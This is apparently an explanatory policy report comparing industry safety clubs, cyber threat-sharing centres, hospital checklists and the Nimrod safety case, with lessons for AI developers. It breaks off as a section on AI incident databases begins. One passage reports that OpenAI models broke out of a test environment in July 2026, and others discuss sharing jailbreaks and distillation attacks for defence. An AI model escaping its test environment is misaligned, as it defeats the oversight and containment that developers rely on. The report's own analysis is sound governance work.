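Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by comparing the costs to the company. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often prevent one by being more attentive. Workers also want to avoid being hurt. Cutting pollution can require rebuilding part of a plant, and the company may gain nothing if the chemical it releases is unregulated.

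### What outside certification changed

Critics had long said that Responsible Care needed outside checks. The programme required members to tell the public about their safety policies, so in 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 facilities with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. In 1996, the association introduced reviews by other companies, but these were not audits and didn't identify violations. When the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, just a quarter of facilities were able and willing to give the information (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

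The association approved outside certification in 2002 and required it from 2005. Every member had to pass an independent audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Outside checks seemed to be what the programme had lacked. Andrew King, who worked on the 2000 study, wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

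Adding third-party certification made no detectable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit.

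The auditors certified management practices, so a company could have an excellent procedure for reviewing its emissions, pass the audit, and emit as much as before. The NRC's inspectors had made a similar mistake at Davis-Besse, where they checked the management controls and missed the problem with the water supply. There may also have been less left to gain, because by 2002 US regulation had come to cover much of what the programme required.

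### Why the two clubs differed

A shared reputation can't explain the difference, because both industries had one. It gives companies a reason to form a club, but what they then do depends on how they can repair that reputation. King and Lenox point out that a chemical trade association can protect its members by improving public opinion instead of reducing pollution. INPO's members were less able to do this, because a second meltdown would have undone any good publicity.

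INPO's members could also see each other's conduct. Engineers from other utilities walked through each plant, and every chief executive saw its grade. Responsible Care's members, by contrast, saw a form each company had filled in about itself. King and Lenox call this kind of membership a "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders.

Weak members of the chemical club could free ride on the better reputation that others earned, with little to fear. A nuclear operator that tried the same would have to answer to its peers, its insurer and possibly the NRC, which Rees calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO was also a smaller club, and regulation limited competition between its members, so helping a struggling utility didn't mean helping a rival.

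The clubs differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The history of Responsible Care is more informative because parts of it are closer to an experiment. Certification added outside checks, left most of the club unchanged, and had no measurable effect. Outside checks are probably not enough if they examine the wrong thing or if failing them has few consequences. The same members, under the same weak rules, also seem to have done better on accidents than on pollution. That suggests a club is best at getting companies to do things they have neglected even though doing them is in their own interest.

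### Which of these conditions do AI developers meet?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Many are about weapons, arms races and international agencies, and work on domestic safety regulation is fairly recent. Critics of the analogy object that AI software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI changes much faster than nuclear technology, and that there is no agreement about its risks. Hatz replies that working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

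The Deepwater Horizon commission liked INPO, the nuclear industry's safety club, but doubted that oil drillers could simply copy it. Nuclear operators ran a limited number of fixed sites with a few well-known designs, whereas drilling technology kept changing and companies feared that inspectors would reveal their secrets to competitors. Frontier AI developers are more like the drillers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's training systems would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete, while an engineer from one utility could inspect another's control room without learning anything that would win customers.

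AI developers share a reputation to some extent. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, Anthropic checked its own tests within days, so it evidently didn't regard the failure as only OpenAI's problem. But customers who lose trust in one AI developer can move to another, while most electricity customers could not switch suppliers. A developer may therefore gain from a rival's accident, unless it frightens people away from AI altogether. Nuclear operators opened their plants to each other after an accident that had frightened the public, at Three Mile Island.

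The small number of leading developers should help, since free riding is easier to notice in a small group. But the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers sharing what members know and doesn't have them inspect and grade one another. A developer can also stay out, since no insurer requires membership for cover. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could change some of this if it checks what developers do as well as what they write down.

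Such checks would probably need full-time inspectors, because visiting rivals would see a company's secrets. INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million in 2010, and it matched industry salaries so that its inspectors knew at least as much as the people they inspected. Matching the pay of leading AI researchers would cost far more per person, though there would be fewer companies to visit.

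The regulator is a weaker point. Laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act allow penalties, but penalties deter violations only if someone is likely to notice them. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and AI developers have no equivalent.

If Responsible Care is a guide, a club of AI developers will do better at preventing harm to its own members than harm to outsiders. Theft of model weights hurts the developer, much as an explosion hurts a chemical company, so developers have good reason to act on each other's warnings about it. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the harm falls mostly on people outside the company, as it does with pollution. Preventing that might require a developer to delay a product or make it less useful, and nothing in the chemical industry's record suggests that a club without real penalties would persuade it to do so.

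## Does sharing threat information between companies improve cybersecurity?

Detailed warnings about cyberattacks do seem to help the people who get them, but many warnings arrive late or lack the context that would make them useful. A company that gets hacked bears much of the damage itself, so it has good reason to act on a rival's warning. A gang that emails a fake invoice to one bank will probably try others within days, and a prompt warning could help them avoid the fraud. US industries have exchanged such warnings for more than 25 years. In 2015 Congress removed much of the legal risk of doing so, but this brought no lasting rise in the number of organisations using the government's own exchange.

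### How one bank warns the others

In 1998, the Clinton administration encouraged the industries that run essential services to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The financial industry opened its own, FS-ISAC, the following year. Its members include banks, insurers, stockbrokers and payment companies, which pay a fee based on their size.

Suppose an employee at Bank A opens an email attachment, and hidden software starts sending passwords to an outside server. Bank A's security team investigates and records threat indicators, which are technical traces suggesting that an attack is coming, under way or has already happened. Here they might be the sender's address, the server's internet address and the attachment's hash, a short code that identifies exact copies of a file. The team sends them to FS-ISAC, with or without the bank's name. Other members can then block the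 server and search their own records for signs that the attackers have already got in.

Bank B can't judge how serious a threat is from an internet address alone. FS-ISAC's analysts compare the address with other members' reports and add what they can about who is behind the attack, which systems are at risk and how to stop it. A Treasury Department office does similar work with intelligence about threats to financial companies. It checks the intelligence with the department's intelligence staff and rewrites it at an unclassified level so that banks can read it, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by federal inspectors general.

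Bank A may want other banks to know about the server without the attackers learning that it has found it. It can label its warning using the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains. The labels tell recipients how far they may pass the warning on:

- **Red:** to nobody else.
- **Amber:** to people who need to know in their own organisation and among its clients. A stricter version, "Amber+Strict", leaves out the clients.
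- **Green:** to others in their community, such as other banks, but not to the public.
- **Clear:** to anyone.

The protocol is a convention, not a law, so it relies on members wanting to stay trusted. A strict label makes Bank A more willing to share but makes the warning harder to use. Someone at Bank B who receives a red warning can't pass it to the colleague who runs the email filter.

### What the law protects

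When competitors such as banks exchange information, they can face antitrust scrutiny because they might use it to fix prices. In April 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

The two agencies said they would apply the rule of reason, a test that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Threat information is usually technical. If one bank tells another which server sent a malicious email, both can protect themselves by blocking that server, but the information doesn't help either bank predict the other's interest rates. The Justice Department had taken a similar view in 2000, when it declined to challenge a plan for energy companies to share cybersecurity information.

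Antitrust law had therefore never been much of a barrier to this kind of sharing. But the statement only described how two agencies meant to act, and customers and competitors could still sue.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they share threat information in the way it authorises, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Act also protects them from other lawsuits over the sharing, and exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure requirements, so a journalist can't get it through a public records request. Sharing is voluntary, but in return for these protections, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

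Congress gave the Act a ten-year life. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored it on November 12, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. It lapsed again for a few days from the end of January 2026 and, after two more extensions, is due to expire on December 11, 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, says he will support a long renewal only if it also restricts government pressure on social media companies (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

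These lapses are a rough test of how much the law matters. Data Protection Report (2025) found that sharing continued during the first lapse, although companies had to reassess their legal risks. Paubox reported that the security chief of Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre, said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among members. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". Both want Congress to renew the Act, so they had no obvious reason to play down the effect.

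The test is weak, though, because the lapses were short and companies had good reason to expect a renewal. Daniel also thought the uncertainty might have deterred organisations that were considering whether to start sharing. That seems plausible, because newcomers have only their lawyers' advice to go on and lack the reassurance of having exchanged warnings for ten years without anything terrible happening.

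### The exchange that companies left

The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to provide a way for companies to send it threat information. The department uses Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that began in 2016. Each participant connects a server to its own security equipment, and indicators then pass between computers without anyone typing them in. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the service.

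The DHS inspector general has reviewed AIS several times. The most recent figures come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The right-hand column includes both indicators and defensive measures, such as a rule for detecting an attack.

| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
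| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The Act was in force throughout, so a loss of legal protection can't explain why two thirds of the participants left after 2020.

The number of items shared mostly depended on one contributor at a time. It collapsed in 2022 when a federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped participating. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity company joined that March and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. The tenfold increase in the total in a year therefore doesn't show that participants in general were sharing more.

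The inspector general attributes the fall in participants partly to CISA not doing enough to recruit new ones. The poor quality of the shared information may have mattered as much. DHS OIG (2022) reviewed 2019 and 2020, when the service was still growing, and found limited progress in improving the information. According to Executive Gov, some of it was not good enough to identify and stop threats, and the indicators lacked context. Participants started leaving soon afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that bad information drove them away, but a company has little reason to maintain a connection that mostly delivers internet addresses with no explanation.

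AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. It is hard to say whether that is good value, because only 10 of the 135 participants the inspector general surveyed replied, all of them private organisations. Those 10 found the service useful, but organisations that answer a survey about a service are more likely than most to be using it.

The joint review by the inspectors general is more positive. It found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024, that agencies had sufficient policies, and that they classified information properly. The inspectors were answering questions that Congress had set in the Act, mainly about procedure and privacy, so an agency could do well on all of them without helping anyone stop an attack. The review also mentions that the Treasury, which has the job of passing threat information to banks, did not use AIS to receive indicators.

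### When a warning works

The best evidence that warnings change what people do comes from an experiment reported in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012). In 2011, Vasek and Moore sent notices about websites spreading malicious software to the people who could clean them up, and sent nothing about a group of similar sites. After 16 days, 62% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 45% of the sites with no notice. Notices that gave little detail worked about as well as no notice.

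This was an easy case because each notice told recipients about a problem they already had. It is harder to act on a warning that attackers might come next week. But the experiment supports AIS users' complaints about a lack of detail, since adding detail made the notices more effective.

Companies can also buy threat information from security firms as a continuously updated list, or "feed". *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading firms and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both firms tracked, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators matched on average.

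Suppose firm B's threat feed contains 4% of the indicators in firm A's. If A's feed is a fair sample of everything those attackers use, B has found only about 4% of the total. The firms probably watch different customers and regions, which would make the sample unfair, so B's real share could be much higher. Low overlap is an argument for pooling, because each contributor adds indicators the others lack, but it also suggests that the pool would miss many.

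The feeds were also slow. When an indicator appeared in both, one firm listed it about a month after the other on average. That delay matters because an attacker can switch to a new server in minutes.

The security analyst David Bianco's "pyramid of pain" (2013) ranks indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders block them. An attacker can change a file's hash or move to a new internet address with almost no effort, but learning a new method of attack takes work. A description of the method therefore stays useful for longer, though a person has to read and interpret it because a firewall can't load it automatically. Automated systems such as AIS are best at spreading the information that goes out of date fastest.

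The exact wording of a jailbreak is probably more like an attacker's internet address, and an explanation of why it works is more like the attacker's method. A rival developer that receives only the wording can block it and still be vulnerable to a reworded version.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. Poor coverage bothered them less than one might expect. They mostly wanted to save their analysts' time, so they valued suppliers that selected what was relevant to them. Selecting relevant information is also the most useful thing an ISAC's analysts can do, and it has become harder.

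### More flaws than people can fix

AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Public records listed more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws on record, and that share has hardly changed. A security team that gives every notice equal attention will therefore spend nearly all its time on flaws that nobody is exploiting. But the team can't ignore the large volume of notices, because if the total has doubled and the share has stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

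Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws found by its AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, in a critical review. About 4% of these flaws had therefore been fixed. The share should rise as maintainers work through recent reports, so it would be unfair to treat the other 96% as failures. But many maintainers are volunteers, and the AI-generated reports add to their work without giving them more time to do it.

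The US government is doing less of the sorting. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending out fewer alerts and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds context to only some records of new flaws. He blamed staff and budget cuts. Energy Department officials have complained of "information-sharing fatigue" from the large number of indicators, although DOE OIG (2026) found no sign that it had affected sharing in 2023 and 2024, before the recent surge.

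AI developers planning an exchange might therefore do better to pay for people who can rank the warnings than to encourage members to send more of them.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. The center would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC dedicated to a technology instead of an industry.

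In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo on an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) was circulating among government departments, with no timeline. He said the government wanted to get the design right so that companies wouldn't later feel they had to create "a separate, parallel group". But the leading US developers had agreed almost a year earlier to share information through the Frontier Model Forum. An AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since Andersen spoke.

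IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that existing centres should share information about AI threats, without a new body being created. IT-ISAC is the technology sector's own centre, so it has an interest in that answer. But the argument has merit because members of an established centre already trust each other, and trust takes years to build. However, an analyst who is good at tracing stolen passwords may not know how to assess a new jailbreak.

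The administration has since created other bodies that do some of the same work. In July 2026, it set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services can share information about flaws that AI has found and avoid duplicating work (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). In October, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The announcement did not mention CISA, which runs AIS and was helping to plan the AI-ISAC (Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026)). In November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

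Experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted want the government to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies. An AI-ISAC could share it roughly as the Treasury does with banks, but a group of developers couldn't do this alone. A company may not know that a foreign intelligence service is planning to steal its model weights until a government tells it.

An AI-ISAC as the Action Plan describes it would still cover only part of what developers learn about safety. The 2015 Act covers information about threats to computer systems, including ways of defeating security controls. This clearly includes attempts to steal model weights and probably includes jailbreaks. Daniel thinks the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he would like Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

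A test result showing that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon is much harder to fit under the Act, because it isn't about an attack on a computer system. Developers who wanted to share that result would have to look for protection elsewhere, possibly in a 2026 bill modeled on the Act.

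## What turns a checklist or an incident report into box-ticking?

Intensive care units in Michigan used a checklist of five precautions in a project that cut one kind of infection by about two thirds. England then ran a programme with nearly the same precautions, and infections fell no faster in the units that had joined than in those still waiting to join. Surgical checklists have a similar history. The first hospitals to try one reported impressive results, but a Canadian province that got all its hospitals to use one saw no clear benefit. The lists barely changed, but the hospitals differed in how staff used them and in how much they had left to improve.

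### Michigan's five precautions

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood along it, and in the early 2000s the resulting infections may have killed up to 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States. As Pronovost, Needham and colleagues reported in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006), the Michigan project asked staff to do five things that US health authorities already recommended:

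- wash their hands;
- use full sterile coverings while inserting the line;
- clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant;
- avoid the vein in the groin if possible;
- take out lines the patient no longer needs.

Since the advice wasn't new, the project concentrated on getting people to follow it. Each unit chose at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work. Researchers coached these leaders by phone every other week and held statewide meetings for them twice a year. Units put the supplies for inserting a line on a single cart. The project also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their kits for inserting lines. Six weeks after the letter, 56 had it in stock.

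Staff used a checklist to make sure doctors followed the precautions. If a doctor skipped one in a non-emergency, colleagues stopped the procedure. Infection-control specialists counted the infections, and each team received its own count every month.

The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median across units fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

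The project had no control group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before it began. But infections fell even more in the units with complete data, and a later randomised trial in other hospitals found that the programme reduced infections faster than they were already falling. The programme probably did reduce infections, though perhaps by less than two thirds.

### A surgical checklist goes from eight hospitals to a province

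The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Team members confirm who the patient is and which operation they are doing, check that the patient has had antibiotics, and count the sponges. They also introduce themselves by name and discuss what might go wrong.

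*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. At each hospital, a local researcher led the work with the managers' support. The team first recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients and told each local leader where the hospital was falling short. Staff then adapted the checklist to their own routine. Among the next 3,955 patients, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

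It is unclear why complications fell after the checklist was introduced. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The conversations may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure them. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out causes other than the checklist.

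A much larger test came from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report how often they used a surgical checklist and published each hospital's figure. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

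Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the study, did not believe these figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it, but teams are more likely to skip steps in an emergency, so the comparison is unfair.

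The Ontario study's results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they don't show that the checklist was useless. But they make a halving of deaths, as in the eight hospitals, very unlikely. Ontario also had less to gain. About 60% of its operations were on patients who went home the same day, a fifth were eye operations, and its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it.

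### England tries to match Michigan

Between 2009 and 2011, nearly all of England's intensive care units took part in a programme called Matching Michigan. Adult units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, which matched the rate achieved in Michigan. But the units had joined in four groups, and each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after joining. Infections that patients had caught before they arrived in intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell just as quickly. Infections were falling across the health service, and the programme made no visible difference to that trend.

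To find out why, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) spent about 910 hours observing staff in 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 people for *Explaining Matching Michigan*. Staff at one unit said the programme had transformed their work. At five it reinforced improvements already under way, and at 11 it changed little. One of the researchers, Julian Bion, was also the programme's senior clinical lead. His role might have biased the study in the programme's favour, but the findings were not very favourable.

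Many English units had improved before the programme began. The government had promoted the same precautions since 2007, and the first group of units started with an infection rate of 3.7, less than half of Michigan's. In any given month, almost two thirds of units had no infections. Units waiting to join could also read about the precautions and adopt them early. The English results therefore don't show that the precautions failed.

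Some units did have room to improve, though, and still changed little.

### What the successful units did differently

Staff in Michigan joined a project run by their own hospital association and a prestigious university. In England, the Matching Michigan programme came from a government agency, after years of infection targets that many staff considered harsh. Doctors and nurses suspected that officials would use the data to shame them.

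The transformed unit had the same agency, training and forms as the others. It also had a young consultant (a senior doctor) who believed in the programme and built a team of doctors and nurses around it. A senior nurse watched each line insertion and interrupted any doctor who made a mistake, including consultants. In another interview, a junior doctor described inserting lines wearing only gloves because a consultant insisted on it. A checklist can't prevent this unless somebody has the authority to enforce it against the consultant.

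Feedback helped only if staff believed it. The transformed unit had thought its infection rate was acceptable, and learning that it was high shocked staff into action. Other units dismissed high rates as bad data. Some took low rates to mean they needed to do nothing, although they hadn't always counted carefully enough to know. Michigan had asked infection-control specialists independent of the units to do the counting, whereas English units could choose their own method.

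Michigan's teams also kept meeting and comparing their work. English units got two training events of a day or less, after which their staff met only online, and few people attended. In Ontario, more than a third of hospitals started using the surgical checklist in April 2010, the first month covered by the published compliance figures. Nearly all of them ran some training or special effort, but the province didn't require operating teams to train together.

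The clearest sign of box-ticking is that staff fill in the checklist after the procedure instead of during it. Only eight of the 17 English units understood that they should use it while inserting the line, and only two did so consistently. The rest thought of it as a record to complete afterwards, when it was too late to remind the doctor to wash their hands.

### Millions of incident reports

England's health service launched the National Reporting and Learning System in 2003 so that hospitals could learn from each other's mistakes. Staff chose the type of incident and the degree of harm from menus, then described what had happened. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5.9 million reports that general hospitals had submitted over about ten years. By 2013 these hospitals were sending more than a million reports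 a year, over seven times as many as NASA now receives from US aviation.

In 70% of the reports, the patient came to no harm. Only 0.9% described severe harm or death, but that is still about 53,000 reports, and each might deserve an investigation. Only 16% recorded what kind of employee wrote them, so analysts often couldn't tell whether a report came from a surgeon or a porter.

Macrae objects partly to the number of reports. About a fifth of the 1.7 million he cites were about patients falling. Hospitals need to know about falls, but after some 300,000 reports, another is unlikely to reveal a new danger, and hospitals could count common falls in some other way. An organisation whose staff diligently keep reporting the same problem is bad at learning.

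Macrae argues that a report is useful in aviation because it starts an investigation. The report can be short, and even partly wrong, because investigators will find out what happened. Health care had little tradition of such investigations, so it collected reports and analysed them as statistics instead, although the number of reports is a poor measure of danger in both fields. Macrae compares the result to the 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that British Airways had in 1989, most of which were only of historical interest.

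Macrae argues from experience, so his essay can't show how often reports lead nowhere. The national system did produce some useful warnings, and he cites one from 2008 about hydrogen peroxide in the water supply for dialysis patients. A research group replied to him in *Opportunities for incident reporting* that it had found lessons in more than 50,000 written reports from primary care, but it agreed that simply collecting more reports was the wrong aim. Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016), in *Patient safety's missing link*, likewise criticize health care for focusing on reporting incidents instead of responding to them.

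Howell and colleagues found no significant link between a hospital's incident-reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were. We would expect this if some hospitals report a lot because they are careful and others because they are dangerous. The result means that nobody can judge a hospital's safety by counting its reports, as England's regulator was trying to do, but it doesn't show that reporting is useless.

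Staff reported somewhat more incidents at hospitals that kept reports confidential and told staff what had changed as a result. They reported fewer where they thought the hospital punished people. These links were weak, and hospitals where staff reported more may have had more changes to tell them about. Still, the links are consistent with NASA's reporting system, where pilots trust the recipient of their reports.

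### Why paperwork replaces safety work

Auditors can't watch every operation, so they check records. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. Organisations respond by producing whatever is easy to audit. In Ontario, a coordinator at each hospital, often a nurse, decided whether the team had completed the checklist for each operation. Completion is much easier to establish than whether the surgeon was listening. The auditors who certified US chemical companies likewise examined management practices instead of emissions.

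A second explanation is reputation. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Following these procedures strictly might disrupt the work, so managers keep them separate from it and avoid checking too closely whether the two match. Every unit in Matching Michigan was supposed to have a safety team, but in many the team existed only in name or did little except produce infection figures, and one met only by email. This didn't require dishonesty; staff at these units were busy and believed they had already solved the problem.

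Rae and Provan distinguish "safety work" from safety itself. They add that some of this work is meant to demonstrate safety to other people, while some physically changes the workplace. Michigan's carts and disinfectant changed the workplace. In the 11 English units where little changed, the main and sometimes only response to the programme was a new system for collecting data. But the transformed unit also collected data, and acted on what it found, so one can't tell from the activity alone whether it will make anyone safer.

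Finally, measures stop working when they become targets, an idea known as Goodhart's law. A hospital that must publish its checklist completion rate can raise it by improving its operations or by being generous about what counts as complete, and the second is easier. A senior nurse in England described hospital executives emailing to ask why the unit hadn't submitted its infection data. "So you go back to just tick boxing," the nurse said. The number of incident reports is even easier to manipulate, because staff can file as many trivial ones as they like.

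Michigan's teams also tried hard to improve a measure, but they were counting infections, which are the harm itself, and the people counting were supposed to be independent of the unit. Counting harm leaves less room for box-ticking than counting forms, though it isn't foolproof, since a doctor who orders fewer blood tests will find fewer infections.

These explanations overlap, and Ontario's near-perfect compliance fits all of them. The medical studies therefore can't show which matters most.

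### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a very hot pipe because of decades-old design flaws.

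The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case that should have found this danger. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, wrote this one between 2001 and 2005, and QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

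BAE's staff had listed a fire in that part of the aircraft as a hazard but treated a fuel leak there as improbable, although Nimrods leaked fuel regularly. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and let the ministry believe they had finished the job. QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly. Most of the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they saw their task as documenting its safety.

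Meyer and Rowan's explanation fits the Nimrod case best. The ministry needed a safety case because its rules required one, and people who already believed the aircraft was safe had no reason to let the document interfere with flying it. Power's explanation fits too, since the officials and advisers checked that a safety case existed but didn't check the aircraft. People did a great deal of safety work without making the Nimrod any safer. Goodhart's law is less useful because, although BAE was under pressure to finish on time, nobody was trying to improve a number.

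Incident reports didn't help either. In November 2004, a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod and damaged nearby parts. Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had treated this and earlier incidents as one-offs, without asking what they had in common. Macrae makes the same complaint about hospitals.

Haddon-Cave had the benefit of hindsight, and even a careful safety case might have missed the pipe. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which had drawn attention away from safety. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and writing them with the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety.

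### Do required steps help the weakest performers?

A required checklist might help bad hospitals even if good ones gain nothing from it. A hospital where staff often forget to give antibiotics should benefit from a rule that makes them check, however grudgingly they do it.

The study of eight hospitals gives this argument some support. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the hospitals in poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% at those in richer ones, though the smaller fall could have been chance. One of the poorer hospitals had been giving antibiotics properly to only 30% of the patients who needed them. With the checklist this rose to 96%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The study therefore shows that weak performers can gain a lot from a checklist. But these hospitals had volunteered, and each had a local leader and supportive managers, so it doesn't show that weak performers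 gain from being forced to use one.

Ontario is a better test of whether compulsion works, and the results there are discouraging. Hospitals that adopted the checklist late, presumably including the reluctant ones, did no better than the early adopters. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six of the 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, which could be chance. But the study didn't separate hospitals by how safe they were at the start, so it could have missed a benefit at the few least safe ones.

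However, some evidence from England suggests that a rule may help a weak organisation if somebody inside it already wants to change. Infections fell across the country during years of government pressure, including in units that hadn't yet joined the programme. Staff who wanted to improve also found a national programme useful, because they could tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory.

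What a rule requires also matters. Michigan's chief executives could satisfy the request for chlorhexidine only by buying some, and an inspector could confirm it by looking in a cupboard, whereas Ontario's hospitals could satisfy the ministry by reporting a percentage. Rules that require a specific, easily checked action are more likely to help an organisation that doesn't care, and the same may be true of standards for AI developers. But few precautions are as simple as stocking a disinfectant, and even a stocked disinfectant helps patients only if staff use it.

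## What can be learned from public databases of AI incidents?

Public databases are a good record of AI harms that have reached the news. They are much less useful to a developer trying to prevent failures, because news stories seldom explain what went wrong inside a system and seldom cover near misses inside companies. The number of records is growing fast, but that doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

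### The main collections

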